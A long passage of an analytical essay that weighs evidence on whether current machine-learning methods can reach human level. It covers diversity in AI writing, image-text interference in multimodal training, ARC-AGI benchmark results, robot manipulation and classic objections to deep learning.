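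Training on summaries and novels modifies current methods, and it helped, which supports the stronger version of the premise in one respect. The result doesn't settle whether the method can reach human level, because the model was compared only with other models. A blind comparison with good novels would be slow and expensive, and it might not be conclusive. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated AI-generated books partly from five sampled passages each, and their agreement was only 0.17, where 1 is perfect.

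### Variety

Readers can't tell from a single story whether its author keeps writing the same one. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarises several comparisons of many texts. In one, 5,760 poems by GPT models tended towards rhyme, four-line stanzas and a narrow vocabulary far more than 3,874 human poems did. In another, plot elements recurred across AI stories, while people rarely recreated each other's plots. Larger models sometimes produced less varied writing than smaller ones, so scale alone may not fix the lack of variety.

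Using several models may not make the writing much more varied either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 25 models on open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers from each. The most similar answers to a request often came from different models, sometimes with identical phrases. This matters because AI Impacts compares a whole set of systems with the whole human population. One novelist who wrote the same story 50 times would probably repeat a lot too, but 25 models should arguably vary as much as different novelists do.

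Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the finding is overstated. The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones, but two sentences about time will look more alike than a sentence about time and a recipe, even if the two sentences express different ideas. Among pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the original study's threshold for similarity. The original study's own pairs exceeded it two to three times as often. On those figures, answering the same request would alone account for a third to a half of the apparent sameness. Schaeffer and colleagues don't settle whether the rest reflects a real hivemind. They found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which suggests that at least some of the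 sameness comes from how people use the models.

Fine-tuning is another source of variety. Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained 30 distinct styles from one model, at a median cost of $81 each. But a person had invented each style, and a test that scores closeness to an existing author can't show whether a machine could invent a new style.

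## Whether images and language interfere within one model

Current methods might reach human level at recognising images and at writing, but only in separate models. A multimodal model uses one network for both tasks, and training it on one can make it worse at the other. If this interference were severe enough, the two tasks would need methods that can't share a network.

### How interference arises

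In a fully shared network, the same parameters process every token, whether it comes from a sentence or a picture. At each training step, a program calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If *g*<sub>text</sub> and *g*<sub>image</sub> are the gradients of the text loss and the image loss, a step of size *η* that follows both changes the text loss by about

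$$\Delta L_{\text{text}}\approx-\eta\left(\lVert g_{\text{text}}\rVert^2+g_{\text{text}}\cdot g_{\text{image}}\right).$$

The squared term is the improvement that text alone would have produced. The product is positive if similar changes would lower both losses, in which case images speed up the learning of text. If the product is negative, images slow it down. For example, if a parameter's text gradient is −2 and its image gradient is 3, the bracket comes to 4 − 6 = −2, so this step makes the model worse at text.

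Conflicting updates from text and images do lasting harm only if the network lacks the capacity to do both tasks well. For example, if the text loss is (*w* − 1)² and the image loss is (*w* + 1)², where *w* is one shared parameter, the best compromise is *w* = 0, which leaves each loss at 1. If each task has its own parameter, both losses can fall to zero.

Images and text may also need different amounts of data. Any computing budget has a best balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that balance differs between images and text, a single network will be the wrong size for at least one of them.

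The effect of captions can also be mistaken for interference between images and language. Pictures usually come with captions, which are short and unlike ordinary prose. A model that trains on many captions may get worse at predicting essays because of the caption text, and the pictures themselves may do no harm.

### Mixture of experts

In each layer of a transformer, a small feed-forward network processes each token after attention. A mixture of experts replaces that feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts. A router, which is itself a small set of learned weights, gives every expert a score *p<sub>i</sub>* for each token *x*. The token goes through only the *k* experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores:

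$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}p_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

In a typical experiment, a layer has 256 experts and each token uses 16 of them. The whole model has 13.5 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion for each token, so it needs about as much computation as an ordinary "dense" network a ninth of its size.

A mixture-of-experts model addresses two causes of interference. It has far more capacity for the same computation, and it can send text and image tokens to different experts, so that conflicting updates change different parameters. A simpler version has just two feed-forward networks in each layer, one for text and one for images, and needs no router.

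### Adding video to text

Most multimodal models start from a language model that is already trained, which makes it hard to tell what the images contributed. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Beyond Language Modeling* by training models from scratch, with next-token prediction for text and a form of diffusion for images and video. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens that included visual data.

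The researchers measured text quality by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 13 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. On web text, training on text and uncaptioned video gave slightly lower perplexity than training on text alone. Adding captioned images raised perplexity the most of any mixture. On a separate collection of notes, which was less like the training text, every mixture, including the one with video, did slightly worse than text alone.

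Tong and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the captions. They compared three sources of captioned images and found that text quality suffered more when the captions differed more from ordinary web text. Three sources is a small sample, but a more controlled experiment supports their explanation. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same text and captions in the same order, giving one model the pictures and the other blank filler. Across model sizes and training budgets, the loss on ordinary text differed by between −0.095% and +0.128%, and average scores on 15 language benchmarks were nearly identical.

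The pictures did help the models predict the text that accompanied them, and this advantage grew from about 3% to 8% as computation increased. But these models took pictures as input and never produced them. Both models in each pair also trained on captions, so the experiment measures the effect of the pictures but not of the captions.

Tong and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed and added visual data, which roughly doubled the computation. Their comparison therefore shows that adding visual data does little damage to a model's command of language. A developer with a fixed computing budget who trains on visual data would still have less computation left for everything else.

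The network's design affected text prediction more than adding images did. In one series of runs, perplexity was 15.93 when text and images shared all feed-forward networks and 15.13 when each had its own. It fell to 12.49 with a mixture of experts and a better image encoding, though much of that last gain probably came from the extra parameters, which help text with or without images. In a fairer comparison between two mixtures of experts with equal budgets, the multimodal model scored 12.3 and the text-only model 12.0, a difference of about 0.025 in loss. The multimodal model still predicted text better than a dense text-only model with the same budget, which scored 13.6.

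### Different needs for data

Tong and colleagues also worked out how the best model size *N* and the best number of training tokens *D* grow with computation *C*. They fitted

$$N\propto C^{a},\qquad D\propto C^{b},\qquad a+b=1.$$

In dense networks, *b* was 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. Substituting one formula into the other gives *D* ∝ *N*<sup>b/a</sup>, which is *N*<sup>1.13</sup> for language and *N*<sup>1.70</sup> for vision. The ratio of visual data to text that a model needs therefore grows as *N*<sup>0.57</sup>. It increases by a factor of 14 from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and by a factor of 51 from 1 billion to a trillion.

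A developer of a very large dense model would have to choose between giving it too few images and giving it more text than is efficient. The extra text would still lower the loss, but using the same computation to train a larger model would lower it more.

With a mixture of experts, *b* was 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision, which halves the gap to 0.05. The same calculation then gives much smaller growth:

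| Network | *b* for text | *b* for vision | Growth in relative need for visual data, 1 to 100 billion parameters | 1 billion to 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | 14 times | 51 times |
| Mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | about 5 times | about 10 times |

For the mixture of experts, these are the parameters active for each token. The gap narrowed mainly because text came to need more data, while the figure for images hardly changed. The larger growth figures are also extrapolated far beyond the training runs, which used up to about 10²¹ operations, whereas a trillion-parameter model would need far more.

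Tong and colleagues conclude that competition between images and language is "a symptom of specific design choices".

### A formula for interference

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, reached a less favourable result. They ran 268 experiments with text, images and audio, using mixtures of experts with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters and up to 150 billion tokens. They then extended the basic scaling law, in which loss falls as model size and data grow, to cover mixed data. For text mixed only with images, and with no data repeated, their formula is

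$$L_{\text{text}}=E+\frac{A}{\left(N e^{c\,h}\right)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\left(D e^{v\,h}\right)^{\beta}},$$

where *D* is the number of text tokens and *h* is the share of the training data that consists of images. If *h* is zero, both exponential factors equal 1 and the formula is the ordinary scaling law.

The coefficient *c* describes how images and text share the model's capacity. It is −0.46 for text, and a negative value means the model behaves as if it had fewer parameters than it does. The coefficient *v* describes transfer from one kind of data to the other. It is −0.558 from images to text, so the model behaves as if it had trained on less text than it did.

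Take a trillion text tokens and 100 billion visual tokens. The researchers use a simple approximation, in which the visual tokens cancel

$$0.558\times\frac{1000}{1100}\times100\approx51$$

billion text tokens. (The exponential itself gives about 49 billion.) Images make up one eleventh of the data, so the model also behaves as if it were about 4% smaller. To compensate, a developer would need roughly 5% more text and a 4% larger model, which together take about 10% more computation. Processing the visual tokens takes about another 10%.

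The penalty is larger in a balanced mixture. If half the data is visual, the model behaves as if it had about a quarter less text and were a fifth smaller. Offsetting this would take about two thirds more computation. But the formula limits the penalty, because *h* can't exceed 1. Even if nearly all the data were visual, less than three times the computation would make up for the loss on text.

The figure of 51 billion is uncertain. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the formula without the largest one to four of the six model sizes, the transfer coefficient from images to text ranged from −0.04 to −0.58. At −0.28, one of the values in that range, the same visual tokens would cancel only 25 billion text tokens. Removing all the transfer terms left the formula's average error almost unchanged, though its worst error rose from 2.16% to 2.61%. In one set of runs, the text loss stayed flat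 when the researchers kept the text at 100 billion tokens and varied how another 50 billion were divided between images and audio. The evidence for capacity sharing is stronger, since removing that term raised the average error by 38%.

Text also affected images, with an overall transfer coefficient of −0.583, but the effect differed between understanding pictures and producing them. Text helped with predicting a caption from a picture (+0.400) but hurt predicting a picture from a caption (−0.716). AI Impacts' premise is about recognising images, which is much closer to predicting captions.

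### Why the results differ

Tong and colleagues found that visual data did almost no damage to text, while Khandelwal and colleagues found a moderate amount, even though both used mixtures of experts. The kind of visual data explains some of the difference. All of Khandelwal and colleagues' images came with captions, and captioned images did the most damage in Tong and colleagues' study.

The two teams also represented pictures differently, which may be why their studies disagree about the need for data. Khandelwal and colleagues converted each picture into a series of codes, which the model predicted one after another like words. Tong and colleagues used vectors and diffusion. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best amount of data grew at about the same rate for text and images, with *b* near 0.50 for both. If the difference in representation explains the disagreement, the widening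 gap between the data needs of text and images comes from some ways of encoding pictures and doesn't apply to images in general.

The designs also differ in their experts. Tong and colleagues' main design had 256 small experts per layer, most of which came to specialise in text without being assigned to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used 16 larger ones, with two active for each token, plus one that was always active. In their largest model, text and images used the 16 experts in almost identical proportions, so both kept updating the same parameters. Tong and colleagues had found that making experts smaller kept improving results on text until the experts were much smaller than those Khandelwal and colleagues used.

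A third study, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (August 2026), helps to choose between these explanations. Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford changed one part of the network at a time. With everything shared, training on both kinds of data raised text perplexity by 0.272 compared with training on text alone, and image generation also got worse. With separate feed-forward networks but shared attention, perplexity fell by 0.211 and image generation improved. Most of the gain disappeared when they separated the attention as well. With every part separate, the results nearly matched those of two independent models. Competition therefore seems to arise mainly in the feed-forward networks, while shared attention lets each kind of data help the other.

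The researchers deliberately used very easy data for this test, with text made of repeated letters and plain coloured backgrounds as images. When natural photographs and real text were used with the same separate feed-forward networks, text perplexity worsened by 0.075, well under 1%. So separating the networks greatly reduces interference but may not remove it.

They also tested how each kind of data affected performance on the others by keeping one fixed at 50 billion tokens and adding up to 200 billion of another. Adding text improved every visual task, including image generation. Adding captioned images to train image understanding made language slightly worse, which the researchers attribute mostly to the wording of the captions. Adding image-generation data had little effect on either language or understanding. The pattern was the same when the model predicted pictures as a series of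 codes, so the codes are probably not the main reason for Khandelwal and colleagues' less favourable result. Sharing experts equally between text and images is a more plausible reason, because that design resembles the fully shared network that did badly. Nobody has confirmed this by training both designs on the same data.

The data mixture and the order of training also matter. In models with 13.5 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers cut image generation from 25% of the data to 5% and gave the difference to text. Language accuracy rose from 52.9% to 54.3%, and visual understanding rose from 41.4% to 43.1% although its share of the data had not changed. In another run, they added images only after 60% of the training, while keeping the total number of visual tokens the same. Both scores were about a point lower than with images from the start. Smaller experiments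 suggest this is because the longer a model trains on text alone, the less attention it later gives to image tokens, even when answering questions about an image.

### Trade-offs in later training

A model can also lose a skill when a later stage of training concentrates on something else. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 billion tokens of text, then on 10 billion of text, 20 billion of images and 20 billion of audio. Its text loss jumped and ended at 2.78, about 7% above what their formula predicted. When the second stage was mostly text, the final loss was within about 1% of the prediction. A sudden change in the mixture can therefore do more damage than training on the same kinds of data together, though the researchers expect longer training to repair it.

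Writing may have suffered in a similar way from the emphasis on mathematics and code. After users complained that GPT-5.2's prose was harder to read than that of earlier models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers in January 2026, "I think we just screwed that up" (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI*, 2026). He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering.

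That doesn't show that training on code damages writing. Altman blamed "limited bandwidth", which suggests that OpenAI's staff neglected writing, and they could have done so even if coding and writing don't conflict inside the network. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* also reports that Altman expected later versions to write better than GPT-4.5, and thought that even models built for coding should write well.

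It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. In *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (November 2026), Fogarty reported that Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, thinks AI writing is getting worse. That is an opinion about AI in general, and answering the question would require blind comparisons of successive models from one developer.

One technical reason to expect writing to lag is that developers can reward answers that a computer can check, but no such check exists for whether a story is good. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models trained without such a check tend to produce fluent text of low quality. When the researchers added automatic rewards for simple features of style, such as sentence length and semicolon use, these features moved back towards human habits, and AI judges scored the writing no lower. The experiment shows that further training can reverse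 some side effects of reward training, though normal sentence lengths don't make a text good.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) proposes a more ambitious fix, which is to train one model to compare and criticise two pieces of creative writing, then use its judgements as the reward for training a second model to write. This brings writing closer to tasks with checkable answers, although the second model can only become as good as the first can recognise. It is also encouraging that inexpensive fine-tuning led readers to prefer AI's imitations of acclaimed authors, because an ability that can be recovered at so little cost had probably not disappeared from the network.

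Training models in other skills can also have side effects that are partly remediable. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), models that improve at mathematics and code may also answer when they should admit ignorance, express the wrong degree of confidence, or follow instructions less closely. The paper calls these problems "neither inevitable nor unique" to training with checkable rewards.

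Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can likewise weaken its reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a remedy that acts directly on the opposed updates. In its simplest form, the technique, called projection, takes the update that would make the model safer and removes the part that points against the update for reasoning:

$$g'_{\text{safety}}=g_{\text{safety}}-\frac{g_{\text{safety}}\cdot g_{\text{reasoning}}}{\lVert g_{\text{reasoning}}\rVert^{2}}\,g_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

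The remaining component is at right angles to the reasoning gradient, so a small step along it leaves the reasoning loss almost unchanged. The researchers report that their version effectively eliminates the harm to reasoning. Projection can work only if the network can improve one skill without harming the other, so its success is evidence that safety and reasoning were not fundamentally opposed.

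### A price or a barrier?

Developers can overcome interference between images and language if a multimodal model can match a specialist model by using more computation, data or parameters. In a scaling law, this kind of interference enlarges the terms that shrink with scale. If the multimodal model's loss instead levels off above the specialist's however much developers add, the interference is a barrier, and it raises the floor *E*.

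Khandelwal and colleagues' formula can't reveal a barrier, because it assumes that other kinds of data don't change the floor, which is the loss on text that would remain with unlimited text and capacity. They argue that pictures should make no difference at that limit. The formula predicted eight of nine losses in new runs to within 2.6%, but those runs were too small to test the floor. Wu and colleagues estimated the floor separately and got 1.829 for models trained with real pictures and 1.831 for models trained with blank filler. They found no sign that pictures raise the floor, at least in the range of sizes they tested.

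Developers can also limit the harm from interference on tasks that involve only one kind of data. They can always give images and text their own parameters throughout, as in the fully separated network that performed like two independent models. This takes at most the resources needed to build a specialist model for each.

A barrier could therefore matter only for tasks that need both images and language, such as answering a written question about a chart. On those tasks, the evidence mostly suggests that the two help each other. In the August study, adding text improved performance on charts and on words within pictures more than on most other visual tasks. Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion of ordinary text gave better answers than one trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions alone.

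To show a barrier, researchers would need to train multimodal models and matching specialists at a series of increasing sizes and find that the gap between them stopped shrinking. The gap would have to persist with separate feed-forward networks, with many small experts and with enough text to offset the captions, since each of these has reduced interference before. It would also have to affect what the models can do, for instance if every improvement in reading a chart made a model worse at reasoning about it in words, whatever the model's size or design.

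No result in these studies looks like that. However, their largest model had only 13.5 billion parameters, and the August study's researchers caution that the balance between help and competition may shift beyond a trillion parameters. The leading developers work at much larger scales and increasingly train their models on text, images and audio together from the start. They would have little reason to do so if the interference kept growing with scale.

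## Abilities said to need a different method

Image recognition and writing both depend on more general abilities, such as working out what causes what, and some researchers argue that networks trained as they are today can't acquire those abilities at any size. Most of these researchers still expect people to find new methods that reach human level. If they're right, only the weaker version of AI Impacts' premise is true.

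### The missing abilities

AI Impacts gathered arguments that human-level AI needs some ability current methods can't produce in its earlier list of objections to those methods. Most of the arguments were published between 2015 and 2019. AI Impacts included any work that plausibly supports pessimism, even if its authors weren't pessimists. It notes that one can answer such an argument by denying that human-level AI needs the ability or by arguing that current methods can produce it.

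In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus invents the word "schmister" for a sister aged over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition knows at once whether they have one, while the networks of the time typically needed thousands of examples to learn a new category. Marcus also argued that people rely on innate knowledge that engineers couldn't yet build into a network, and that people learn abstract rules where networks pick up statistical patterns. For example, someone who has learned to double a number can double one they have never seen, but a network may be reliable only close to its training examples.

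In 2017, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested recurrent networks for compositionality, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. They trained the networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but taught them "jump" only on its own. The networks nearly always failed at "jump twice".

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, made the most precise objection. Suppose storms come on 10% of days, and a barometer's needle falls before 90% of storms but on only 5% of other days. Then

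$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{needle low})=\frac{0.1\times0.9}{(0.1\times0.9)+(0.9\times0.05)}\approx0.67.$$

Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring on a storm, so

$$P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{needle low}))=0.10.$$

Pearl argued in 2018 that fitting observations, however many there are, can't answer questions about interventions without some model of what causes what. For example, a system that has only observed barometers and the weather can learn how likely a storm is when the needle falls. It can't learn from that data how likely a storm would be if someone pushed the needle down, because the data could look exactly the same in a world where falling needles caused storms.

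The list also includes common sense and handling objects with a robot arm. Rodney Brooks is one of the sources for the first, and he saw little progress on the second in decades.

### Puzzles that resisted scaling

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes each puzzle as a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, in which the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and must produce the second. In a simple puzzle, the pairs might show green outlines of various shapes, empty in the first grid and filled with yellow in the second. A child can see that a new outline should be filled with yellow too. The next puzzle has a different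 rule, so remembering this one helps little.

An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver gets two attempts. A 10 by 10 grid has 10<sup>100</sup> possible colourings, so random guessing has almost no chance of working.

Chollet designed the puzzles to need more than scaling, and for years larger language models did badly at them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version of the test, reports that developers scaled their basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. Yet the best score by any method was only about 34%.

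The best early entries searched through short programs for one that fitted the examples, without using a neural network. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) dates the first successful transformer entries to 2023. They used test-time training, which trains the network a little further on each puzzle's examples before it answers. In 2024, methods that adapt to each puzzle in this way raised the best competition score to 55.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3, trained with rewards to reason at length before answering, reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

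ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no special training can solve all of it, but the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. The winner combined a 4-billion-parameter model with artificially generated puzzles and test-time training. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed the 85% target.

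Entries run offline for at most twelve hours on four graphics processors, so nobody could win by renting a data centre. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* estimates that an open model with 27 billion parameters can write about 21 million tokens in that time. That is about 62,000 tokens for each test grid, enough for one long attempt.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. It starts from an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware. Several copies of the model work separately, each writing, running and revising a program that might turn the first grids into the second. Another step then inspects the solutions and corrects the answers. One of the submissions also used further training by reward. Frieder credits the result to many complementary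 choices rather than to any single component.

Other designs have solved some of the puzzles. Faisal mentions a network of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that their program, which has no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples and costs $0.000035 per puzzle.

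### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. This is a direct, if simple, test of causal learning, because a player who presses a button to see what changes is intervening, not only watching like the systems Pearl's objection applies to.

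The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. In 2016 Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues pointed to the same kind of gap between machines and people that ARC-AGI-3 measures. A network that had practised the game Frostbite for about 924 hours scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player with about two hours' experience.

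The best verified score from a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a special one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two set-ups differ in the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes its moves to the game and controls what stays in its memory. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The special harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the history when it gets too long. Neither harness contains information about the games. Across all levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored at least 96.7% in the special harness, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard one.

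OpenAI had found the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped older moves from the record. Changing those two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to all users and the developer did not build them for the test.

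Changing the kind of memory in the harness raised the same weights' score from 62.7% to 99.9%, so the model could already work out the rules, and much of the shortfall came from losing track of them. But Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with the better settings, so most of the gap between that and 99.9% probably came from the newer model.

#### Rules in the model's own shorthand

Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. In one game with extending and rotating mechanisms, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The number after each verb identifies a mechanism by its colour, and the last number is the length to set. Other notes gave the coordinates of each operation's control, or recorded the turn and the player's position, direction and what the player was carrying. The notation separates the general operation from the particular object and length,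 so Astra could reuse it in new positions.

In a more elaborate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that requires the model to write the game's rules as a program, test the program against every move so far and use it to plan. With this harness, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games without any change to its weights, though the researchers used more reasoning to rerun games on which it scored below 80 and kept the better result.

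A defender of Marcus could say that the programs supply the missing symbols, so these successes prove that a hybrid is needed. That is a fair reading of Zeng and colleagues' result. It is less convincing for Astra's 99.9%, because the harness used for that score preserved the model's reasoning but gave it no programs to run.

#### How human is 99.9%?

Astra, at its highest effort setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating AI from people even after AI could finish the games, but acknowledges that it no longer does. The baseline is demanding because it counts only players who finished a level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

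AI has reached human level on this test, but it still costs much more than people do. Astra's best run cost $18,817. Human testers received about $12.78 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,000 completed games, far more than the test contains.

ARC Prize also says these results don't amount to general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Learning cause and effect is harder in medicine or economics, where chance and hidden causes make an action's effect hard to identify and many experiments are impossible.

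### Robot arms and humanoids

Robot manipulation used to improve slowly and now improves fast, but many household jobs remain unsolved. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). A Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), compares some of the new model's results with those of the model it replaces. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

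On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in order with 96% success. One model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. 凤凰网科技 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials this involved or how fast the robot worked. If the 96% applies to each bracket, the robot would get all ten brackets in a set of ten right only 66% of the time.

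General language models can now control robots as well. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave each model five practice runs at a task with a simulated humanoid, then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Each model kept only the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts over ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts between them, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

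Cloth itself is probably not the obstacle. On real two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the model's average success rate over 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times, was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Delicate contact has been harder than simple grasping. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in two of 20.

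These models also react slowly. GPT-6 Astra chose where the robot's hand should go, and ordinary control software worked out the joint angles. When the model tried to control a four-legged robot's walk directly, at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds because it couldn't reason fast enough.

Even so, general language models now rank first and second in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system built specifically for robots. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

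### Scoring the list

| Claimed obstacle | Relevant evidence in 2025 and 2026 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic rules | Game notes in an invented notation; working programs | Overcome on these tests |
| Causal models | Discovering how unfamiliar games work by acting | Overcome where rules are fixed |
| Compositionality | Combining several mechanics in one plan | Overcome on these tests |
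| Innate knowledge | Small networks trained from scratch on ARC puzzles | Weakened |
| Transfer | General models at the top of a robot ranking | Partly overcome |
| Data hunger | Few actions needed to learn a new game | Overcome per task, not in total |
| Robot manipulation | 41.2% on 16 real tasks | Still lags, improving quickly |
| Common sense | Low scores on intuitive questions about images and video | Still lags |

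Lake and Baroni did much to answer their own objection about compositionality. In 2023 they took an ordinary transformer, the same general design as today's language models, and changed how it was trained. After training on a stream of small invented languages, it combined new words about as systematically as people did.

The innate-knowledge objection is that people need prior knowledge and that a network can't acquire it by learning. The small networks are evidence against the second claim. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a transformer only on ARC puzzles for an hour and a half, and it solved 44% of the first version's public test. It got only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so this modest training achieved little there. Vakde also notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the test needs, which makes them a good substitute for innate knowledge here but perhaps not elsewhere.

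Whether a model needs more data than a person depends on whether one counts only the data for the new task or all the training data as well. GPT-6 Astra can learn a new game from fewer actions than a person needs, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. Such a model no longer has trouble with Marcus's "schmister", a made-up word that people can learn from a single definition, but the total amount of data is still a problem for anyone who wants machines to learn as people do.

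ARC tests almost no everyday common sense, because Chollet kept cultural and factual knowledge out of the puzzles. Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test of intuitive visual reasoning on which people still far outscore AI, comes closer to testing it, as do chores like dishes and laundry. Of the abilities on the list, common sense is therefore the one on which current methods have made the least progress, at least where it involves physical things.

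### Where "different" begins

Whether closing these gaps required different methods depends on what one would have counted as the same method. The table applies two possible standards to the largest gains.

| Gain | What contributed most | Did scale alone do it? | Did it need an idea unknown in August 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | Training on each puzzle; reward training on long reasoning | No | No |
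| ARC-AGI-2 competition, 2026 | Better open models that write and test programs | No | None known |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | A stronger model that keeps its reasoning | No | None known |
| Robot control, 2026 | General models with ordinary control software | Unclear | None known |

If "current methods" means only making the language models of 2022 larger, Chollet was right and the stronger version of AI Impacts' premise has already failed, because a more than 10,000-fold increase in scale improved results on ARC very little. But AI Impacts' definition covers any technique already known, and the techniques behind the later successes all existed in some form before August 2022, when AI Impacts made its claim. Researchers had already trained networks by reward, had them write out intermediate steps, let them write code, searched among candidate answers and adapted networks to individual test items.

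That date can serve as the cutoff. A method is different if its success depends on an idea that nobody had published by August 2022, or if a trained neural network no longer performs most of the task. Researchers can check the first condition by searching the literature for the idea, then removing it from the method and measuring how much performance drops. The second condition is needed because searching through symbolic programs is an old idea, so under the first condition alone, Case and Danger's system would count as the same method as GPT-6 Astra.

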